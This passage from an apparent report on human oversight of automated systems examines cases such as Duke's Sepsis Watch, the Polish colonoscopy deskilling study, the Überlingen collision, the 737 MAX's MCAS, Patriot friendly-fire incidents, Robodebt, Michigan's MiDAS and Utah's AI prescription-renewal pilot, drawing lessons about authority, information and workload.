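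Radiologists in all three departments looked at the AI's results, but in two departments the results rarely affected the diagnosis. A hospital that only counted how often radiologists opened the results would have missed this difference.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

At Urbanside, the person who checked the AI's answer also made the diagnosis. Duke University Hospital gave those jobs to different people when it introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning model that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early.

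According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, the project team wanted a routine that placed little burden on front-line staff. From 5 November 2018, rapid response nurses based in the cardiac intensive care unit reviewed the results and passed warnings to doctors in the emergency department.

Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious, and they asked Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, why the program had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. She had to persuade someone with more formal authority than she had, without being able to explain the warning.

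In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses made the arrangement work. The nurses had to manage the professional hierarchy between themselves and doctors, choose how to communicate a risk score, and deal with the feelings an unwelcome call could provoke. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the study, they also drew on their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the nurses had to restore the usual flow of information and authority after the software disrupted it. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work.

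The work a system requires is easy to underestimate. If Duke had measured only the time doctors spent on Sepsis Watch, it would have missed the hours nurses spent reviewing scores, finding the right moment to call doctors and persuading them. A hospital that copied the software without giving nurses time for this work might get much worse results.

This evidence comes from interviews and observation. An earlier paper on the same project, Elish (2018), drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke. These methods are good for discovering work that managers hadn't planned for, but they can't show how many patients received treatment sooner or whether doctors would have come to accept the warnings without the nurses' efforts.

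### Justifying a disagreement

Practitioners may also have to defend their decisions to people who were not involved in making them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a child protection agency in Wisconsin, follows cases from referral onwards and finds that algorithms were used in several of the critical decisions. Staff used them under pressure from legislation and their own organisation, and their relations with the courts were often tense. A caseworker in that position must consider how a decision will look to a supervisor or judge as well as whether it is right for the family.

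Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overruled an AI might encourage them to investigate its answers properly. The requirement might also make it easier to agree with the AI than to overrule it. Suppose a caseworker handles 20 cases a day and doubts the AI's score in five. If each override needs a five-minute written explanation and agreement needs none, overriding all five means 25 minutes of writing. On a busy day, that gives her a reason to accept a score she thinks is wrong.

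An organisation could reduce that difference by asking for a short explanation in a random sample of all cases, including those where the practitioner agreed. This would also record why people accept advice, which override logs rarely do. The total amount of writing could stay the same if supervisors asked about fewer overrides.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Using an automated system every day may weaken the skill practitioners need to investigate its doubtful outputs. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, says a colonoscopy study provides the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling from AI.

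In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths in the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was switched off.

The study took place at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done before the change with 648 done afterwards without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

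Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a drop of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the drop reflects a real change in the doctors, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000 than before.

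The centres randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI only in the second period, so the comparison between the two periods was not randomised and the patients might have differed. Those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a younger group in the second period could have produced a drop by itself. However, adjusting for factors that included age and sex made the decline slightly larger, which counts against this explanation. The odds of finding an adenoma after the change were 0.73 times the earlier odds before adjustment and 0.69 times after it. The adjustment could not account for differences that nobody had recorded.

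Doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The 648 later colonoscopies were only those assigned to be done without AI. If random assignment split the procedures roughly in half, the centres did about 1,300 in that period, compared with 795 in a first period of similar length. Doctors working faster might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. No centre went without AI throughout the study, so other changes that winter could also have contributed.

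The small number of doctors, only 19, adds another uncertainty. The published confidence interval is almost identical to one calculated by treating every colonoscopy as independent. But colonoscopies by the same doctor all depend on that doctor's skill, and if some doctors got much worse while others improved, the true margin of error would be wider. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk offer some reassurance that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

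### Lost skill or lost vigilance

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The second period lasted only a few months, which seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. They may have become used to the software pointing things out and searched less carefully when it didn't. Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as an effect on doctors' behaviour.

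Researchers could test whether the doctors had become less vigilant or had lost ability by showing them recorded colonoscopies and asking them to search as carefully as they can. Doctors who had only become less vigilant should do about as well as before, while those who had lost ability should still miss more. A reminder or a slower examination might restore vigilance, but lost ability would require practice.

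Regular practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. If about half of the later procedures took place without AI, these doctors were still doing far more unaided work than the short daily sessions Bainbridge proposed for plant operators, yet their detection rate fell. Alternatively, something other than lack of practice may have caused the decline.

Patients are affected when the software is unavailable. Suppose a centre's detection rate is four percentage points above its original level when AI is running, but six points below it when AI isn't. The centre's average rate improves only if AI is running for more than 60% of procedures. At 90%, the average is three points higher than before the centre bought the software, and at 50% it is one point lower.

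That comparison also covers only procedures in which the Polish doctors knew beforehand that they would be working without AI. If the software failed halfway through, a doctor might not realise that it had stopped marking growths, and would have to start searching unaided for growths she had half expected it to find. A centre that relies on its doctors as a backup therefore needs to measure how they perform without AI, since their results with it would not show the decline.

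The study included no beginners, who face a different risk. A trainee who uses AI from the first day may never acquire the skill that a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies could lose. Physicians seem to worry more about trainees' skills than about their own. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned that current students and residents would lose skills because of AI, 40% had the same concern about colleagues, and 28% about themselves. Concern about their own skills was more common among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 years (21%).

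These figures measure worry, and people often think others are more at risk than they are themselves. But the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives some support to the concern about trainees, since experience helped mainly when the AI was wrong. If that protection comes from years of reading images unaided, training with AI from the start could leave a hospital with fewer people who can notice its software's mistakes.

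Emanuel and colleagues treat deskilling as one reason to expect that AI alone will eventually outperform doctors who use it. That loss of skill could instead justify more training without AI, at least where hospitals still expect doctors to take over when the software fails. Which response makes sense depends on how often the software fails and how much harm a failure would do.

### The autonomy doctors had already lost

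Deskilling limits what practitioners are able to do with their authority. Employers and insurers had restricted that authority before these systems arrived.

In *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, a 2025 opinion article, Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi write that many physicians in the United States owned their practices in the first decade of this century and could decide for themselves whether a new technology was worth buying. Most have since become employees of hospitals or other large organisations and have had to work with the electronic systems used there. Takahashi and colleagues warn that employers may leave physicians out of decisions about AI in the same way.

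Only 23% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey owned all or part of their practice, but 55% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. A physician can have formal authority over each patient's care and still have no influence over which software the hospital buys, when its alerts appear, or how many patients the physician must see while responding to them.

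Frances Mei Hardin argues in GMJ News' *AI in Medicine* (2026) that AI reflects the erosion of physicians' autonomy more than it causes it. In her view, insurers' requirements, administrative work and productivity measures were displacing clinical judgment long before algorithms were introduced. An insurer can refuse to pay for the treatment a doctor has chosen, and a target for the number of visits can leave the doctor too little time to question the usual treatment.

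The radiology study partly supports this view. Breast radiologists had formal authority to accept or reject every AI mark, but a schedule of more than 100 patients a day gave them little chance to investigate one. The AI made this workload restriction visible by adding marks they had no time to check. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a Digital Medicine Society report prepared for a meeting on the physician's role, similarly states that many current oversight arrangements do not reliably give clinicians the time, information and authority to question an output.

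But some of the burden is new. A busy radiologist asks a colleague for a second opinion only when she is unsure, whereas the software at Urbanside gave one on every case without explaining it. Before Sepsis Watch, the nurses at Duke had no sepsis scores to explain. And if the Polish study is right about the cause of the decline, AI itself changed how doctors worked, because the decline could have happened without any change by their employers or insurers.

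AI can also strengthen the older restrictions. In 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies opposing the use of AI to replace physician review when insurers decide what to cover, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. A program that let an insurer assess claims faster could extend the insurer's control over treatment without advising the doctor.

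Productivity targets may determine whether AI gives doctors more or less control over their work. In pilot projects, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes reduced the time doctors spent on documentation by 31% to 47%, the Digital Medicine Society reports, but it also introduced factual errors that doctors had to find and correct. A doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would save 37 to 56 minutes, which she could use to check the drafts properly and think about difficult patients. If her employer added two 20-minute visits instead, they would take up most or all of that time and give her two more sets of notes to check.

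## What accident reports and public inquiries found

Air accident investigators can often establish exactly how a crew's use of automation led to a bad decision, because flight recorders preserve what the crew said, how they moved the controls and what information the automatic systems gave them. Hospitals seldom learn this much about bad decisions made with a program. Public inquiries can use documents and testimony to reconstruct decisions in a similar way. Accident reports and inquiries are good evidence of how a division of authority fails, but little evidence of how often, because investigators don't examine the flights and benefit claims that went well.

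Investigators also know the outcome, and this hindsight can make either the operator or the machine look worse than it was. They may forget that a pilot who obeyed a wrong order could not tell it was wrong, or overlook the accidents a machine had prevented before it gave a wrong order.

### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Their courses crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

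Each aircraft also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It first warns pilots that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft move apart.

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

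| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Begins to descend; TCAS says to climb | TCAS says to descend, and the pilot complies | |
| 29 | Acknowledges the controller and keeps descending | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS says to descend faster | |
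| 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS says to climb faster | | |

Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet and collided. All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, noticed the contradiction and pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, but pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left.

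Either set of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart. The BFU concluded that the controller spoke too late to maintain the required distance, but that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS had instructed one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, which would also have separated them. The danger arose because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. A rule for both crews on which to follow would have helped even if the controller and TCAS were equally reliable.

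The existing rules were unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. In training guidance issued in 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. ICAO (2002) quoted this guidance in a letter to governments shortly after the collision. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had taken TCAS training, but could not practise in simulators because they lacked the equipment.

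The controller had formal authority over all of Zurich's airspace, but conditions that night left him little ability to exercise it. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two desks, with two radio frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales, and was preoccupied with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him it was off. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning but could not reach Zurich because the telephone lines were down.

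The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the staffing of the control centre as systemic causes.

### Giving the machine priority

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747 pilot continued a descent that a controller had approved, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot of the other aircraft, a DC-10, followed his own TCAS instruction to descend. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft missed each other by about 10 metres because the pilots could see each other and manoeuvred violently at the last moment.

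After the two accidents, ICAO strengthened its rules. Its amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall or approaching ground take precedence over the advisory.

The rule exists because the controller may not know what TCAS has told the crews. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller can unknowingly contradict an advisory, while the advisories to the two aircraft complement each other. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in ordinary flight, and TCAS takes priority only in the final moments before a possible collision.

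Under the same rules, pilots may still exercise their "full authority" to avoid a collision. They can therefore respond to a danger TCAS has missed, but the rule also depends on their compliance.

In practice, pilots often do not follow TCAS resolution advisories (RAs). *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings in busy European airspace. *What's going on up there?*, an article by the same researchers about this work, reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases, they either failed to follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction.

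The 38% figure probably makes pilots look slower than they are. The stricter of the study's two methods checks an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Pilots normally have five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who took the full five seconds and then responded correctly would therefore narrowly fail the test. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

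Part of the problem may be that pilots rarely need this skill. The recordings contained 1,256 initial advisories in just over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about once a decade. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms. However, Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots did not follow advisories, and some may have ignored one because they could see the other aircraft. Their data suggest that compliance matters, since aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots followed the advisory.

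### Letting the aircraft act

Airbus had already begun to automate the response. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*, it equipped its A380 and A350 airliners to fly the avoidance manoeuvre without any action by the pilot, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The ICAO rule had given TCAS priority over the controller, but pilots without this equipment still had to carry out TCAS instructions by hand.

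The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who lost consciousness during a training flight in Arizona in 2016.

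This is strong evidence that reducing a person's authority can make a narrow task safer. An unconscious pilot cannot approve a recommendation, and a disoriented pilot may reject a correct one. The system also waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have acted, so it seldom interferes with a deliberate manoeuvre. The correct response is nearly always to level the wings and climb, whereas few decisions in medicine or child protection have such a simple answer. The number of pilots saved does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily, or whether some of those pilots would have recovered in time.

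Aircraft manufacturers disagree about how much computers should restrict pilots. On Airbus jets from the A320 onwards, the computers normally prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply, however hard they move the controls. The controls on Boeing's 777 and 787 become harder to move near such limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed them.

A firm limit lets a frightened pilot pull back as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without risking a stall. A limit that the pilot can override with force helps in an emergency the designers did not foresee, when overstressing the aircraft may be better than hitting something. Accident reports cannot show which approach is safer, because they do not record how often a limit prevented a stall, and the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

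Both approaches also depend on accurate information. Airbus computers remove some limits when important sensors fail or disagree, because a limit based on a false reading could force the aircraft into danger.

### MCAS and the pilots who did not know about it

On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic system repeatedly forced the nose down because of a false reading. Two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make it unstable in rare conditions. The pilot James Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to correct this without having to seek a new aircraft type certificate or require more pilot training. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down.

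On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

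The pilots had the formal authority to overrule MCAS, and two cockpit switches would have let them cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But they had no explanation of what was happening. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access. HeraldNet quotes the head of the investigation as saying that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS.

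Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a malfunction quickly. It followed American regulators' guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not tested repeated false activations in the simulator. One unexpected push is fairly easy to correct, but a series of pushes accompanied by other warnings is much harder to understand.

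In hindsight, the aircraft's previous flight can support either side. A different crew faced the same fault, cut the motor's power with the switches, and landed safely, so someone inclined to blame the pilots could conclude that flight 610 was survivable. But that crew had help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and a safety system should not depend on a third person happening to be there. Albright accepts the criticism of the design but worries that blaming the aircraft distracts from the need for better pilot training. The investigators' findings are consistent with concerns about both design and training.

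FOX 13 Seattle reports that a similar malfunction caused an Ethiopian Airlines MAX to crash five months after the first accident, killing 157 people and leading to a worldwide grounding. Boeing and the American regulator had already issued instructions for handling the fault. Pilots needed to know about MCAS, but telling them was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

Before airlines could fly the MAX again, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it detected a high nose. Boeing also limited the system's force so that pilots could always counter it with the control column. Regulators required simulator training. These changes made pilots' authority more effective and made the automatic system less likely to need correcting.

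MCAS and the F-16's system can both move an aircraft without the pilot's approval, but they differ in more than how much control the pilot gives up. The F-16's system intervenes briefly to prevent an imminent crash and then returns control, while the original MCAS could keep acting on a single bad reading even as the pilots tried to counter it.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged the batteries a substantial success. Their crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one.

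But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three crew members. In another incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning from a mission on 22 March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that several factors contributed. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the rules for opening fire did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's crew were unaware of the problem because their equipment appeared to be working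 normally.

The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also mentions "autonomous Patriot battery operation". The phrase means the battery was operating apart from the wider command network, not that its software fired without human involvement. The crew had formal authority over the launch but little independent information they could use to question the classification. The Defense Science Board found more generally that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because different air defence systems shared information poorly.

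DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence. If the crew did as the procedures required, punishing them would not have stopped the next crew from doing the same.

The Board found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, which might leave no time to investigate each target. In Iraq, however, there were about 41,000 friendly flights and only nine missiles.

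Even a very accurate classifier is dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine real missiles, it would produce about two false alarms, so nearly one alarm in five would be for a friendly aircraft. In an attack with 200 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same classifier would probably produce no false alarms. Operators who learned to trust it in such an attack would be badly prepared for conditions where missiles are rare.

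The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. ICAO had responded to Überlingen by telling pilots to follow TCAS. The two recommendations are compatible because the consequences of a mistake differ. An unnecessary TCAS manoeuvre usually changes an aircraft's altitude only slightly, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board. An unnecessary Patriot launch can kill a friendly aircrew. More control would have helped the Patriot crews only if they also had time and better information, so the Board also wanted the identification equipment and the links between systems fixed.

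### Robodebt

Unlike the Tupolev's crew, who had less than a minute to resolve two conflicting instructions, Australian officials had years to correct Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, which began in 2015. Under Australian rules, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual income. According to *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in the magazine LSJ, the department spread that income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what recipients had declared. A discrepancy could lead to a debt.

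A hypothetical example shows the error. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives benefits. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging her annual income of $13,000 gives $500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150, the calculation produces a debt of $175 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,275 in total, even though she owes nothing.

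Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry says it was especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

An officer who looked at the student's payslips or telephoned her employer would have found the mistake quickly. Robodebt largely replaced such checks with a demand that recipients explain the discrepancy. Joel Townsend, who directs a university's law clinics, told LSJ that the scheme effectively shifted the burden of proof from the benefits agency to recipients. The supposed overpayments went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from casual jobs they had left years earlier. Someone who failed to respond could be given a debt that no official had properly checked.

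Removing caseworkers therefore eliminated both the final approval and the job of gathering the missing facts. Under Robodebt, the recipients knew those facts, but they had no authority over the decision, and many lacked the documents to prove they were right.

As used in the Robodebt scheme, income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarises the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." But putting an officer back in charge of approving each debt would not have been enough, because an officer who had to accept averaged income as proof would have approved the same false debts.

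Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunal members repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, but the scheme remained in place. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed without stopping the department from sending the same kind of demand to others. Gaube and colleagues describe this gap between authority over a case and authority over the system.

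Managers and ministers had the broader authority over the Robodebt scheme. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. In its 2023 report, the royal commission criticised both the scheme's design and the suppression of concerns. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

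The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The software carried out a simple calculation without malfunctioning in any unusual way, but officials should not have used the result as proof of a debt.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. An employer may have reported wages for a different period, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question. A caseworker could ask about either possibility before accusing anyone.

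MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this error rate applied to determinations the computer system made. If that rate held for all the flagged cases, nearly 50,000 findings would have been wrong, but the reviewed cases may not have been typical.

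The 93% figure is the share of accusations in the review that were wrong, not the share of all benefit claims that MiDAS handled wrongly. It also doesn't show how many false accusations caseworkers would have made on their own. It is still strong evidence against letting such accusations take effect without investigation.

People who wanted to challenge a finding also had trouble understanding it, and a right to appeal gives little protection to someone who does not know what evidence to answer. FOX 17 reports that the state's auditor said the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud. Some innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

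In autumn 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. That could restore some of what caseworkers had contributed, if the employees had the means and time to contact claimants and employers. An employee who saw only the mismatch and the word "fraud" would have little basis for disagreeing. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) described the agency's technology from that period as "antiquated" and said the agency still planned to replace that technology.

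## Medical systems that act without a practitioner's approval

Robodebt and MiDAS took decisions away from caseworkers, who could have gathered the facts the systems lacked. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work alone by 2030, but regulators have already let software make a few medical decisions without a practitioner approving each one. Regulators began with narrow tasks for which the software could collect most of the relevant facts itself.

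### An eye test with two answers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye long before a patient notices any loss of sight. Patients therefore need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. With IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a primary care clinic can test for this damage during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist, and if not, it recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor interprets the photographs first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2018.

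The main trial, by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), compared the software with specialist graders. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). If 100 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have more than mild disease, the software will refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer about 84 of the other 900.

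An unnecessary referral means an extra visit for the patient. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next annual test may still catch it in time if the patient returns. Someone who has just had a reassuring result may not. The software also checks for only one disease, whereas a specialist might notice another.

The system's maker accepts liability for its diagnoses, so a primary care doctor who can't read retinal photographs isn't held responsible for a result she couldn't have checked.

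In a later trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI test at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others. Much of that difference probably came from testing patients at the clinic. Of the 25 patients with abnormal AI results, 16 saw a specialist. Nobody followed up the other nine results, which may or may not have been correct. Neither trial measured whether the system prevents blindness.

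### Setting limits instead of doses

Patients who start long-acting insulin usually need several dose increases before their morning blood sugar reaches its target. If a clinician has to approve each increase, reaching the target can take months. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives dosing instructions directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

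A clinician can keep authority over a dosing policy while giving up authority over each dose. Suppose a doctor tells the system to raise a patient's dose by 2 units every three days while her morning readings are too high, to cut it by 4 units after any low reading, and never to exceed 50 units. If the patient starts at 10 units and needs 30, she will get ten increases in about a month, none of which the doctor approved individually.

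Limits can make individual mistakes less dangerous. Under this rule, one falsely high reading can add only 2 units before the next scheduled increase. But a mistake in the policy affects every dose that follows, and every patient if a clinic uses the same settings for all of them.

Limits also have to cover facts that the doctor would have noticed. A patient who is vomiting and can't eat may need less insulin even if her last blood sugar reading was high. A system that uses only blood sugar readings will miss this, much as Meehl's table missed the broken leg. The doctor can require a question about illness and have the system stop if the patient answers yes, but the doctor has to think of that beforehand.

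In the voice-based insulin trial described earlier (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), patients using the program reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, which supports the claim that this arrangement is faster. The median for standard care is given only as "more than 56" days because fewer than half of those patients had reached the right dose when the trial ended after 56 days. With only 32 patients, the trial was too small to show how often the program would cause dangerously low blood sugar. It also didn't compare the program with regular phone calls from a nurse every few days, which might have worked just as quickly.

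### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether they have side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It can then approve another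 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex, or the answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, contraceptives and antidepressants. It excludes controlled drugs, and the company also left out injections. Officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy write in their *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. However, it includes the diabetes drug metformin, and they note that kidney tests are relevant to patients who take it.

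The agreement reduces the doctor's role in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of these stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases.

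Seven months after Utah launched its AI prescription renewals, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance, Fierce Healthcare reports. Early reports that the state was letting AI renew prescriptions "without human oversight", as Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* put it, were premature. The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025 and can extend it once, by up to a year. Without an extension, it could end before the AI has renewed any prescriptions on its own.

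The first two stages can detect common problems but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 84. If they found none in 1,250, it could still be as high as about one in 400. In the third stage, there would be at least a 90% chance that the monthly review would miss a given dangerous renewal.

### What the first five months showed

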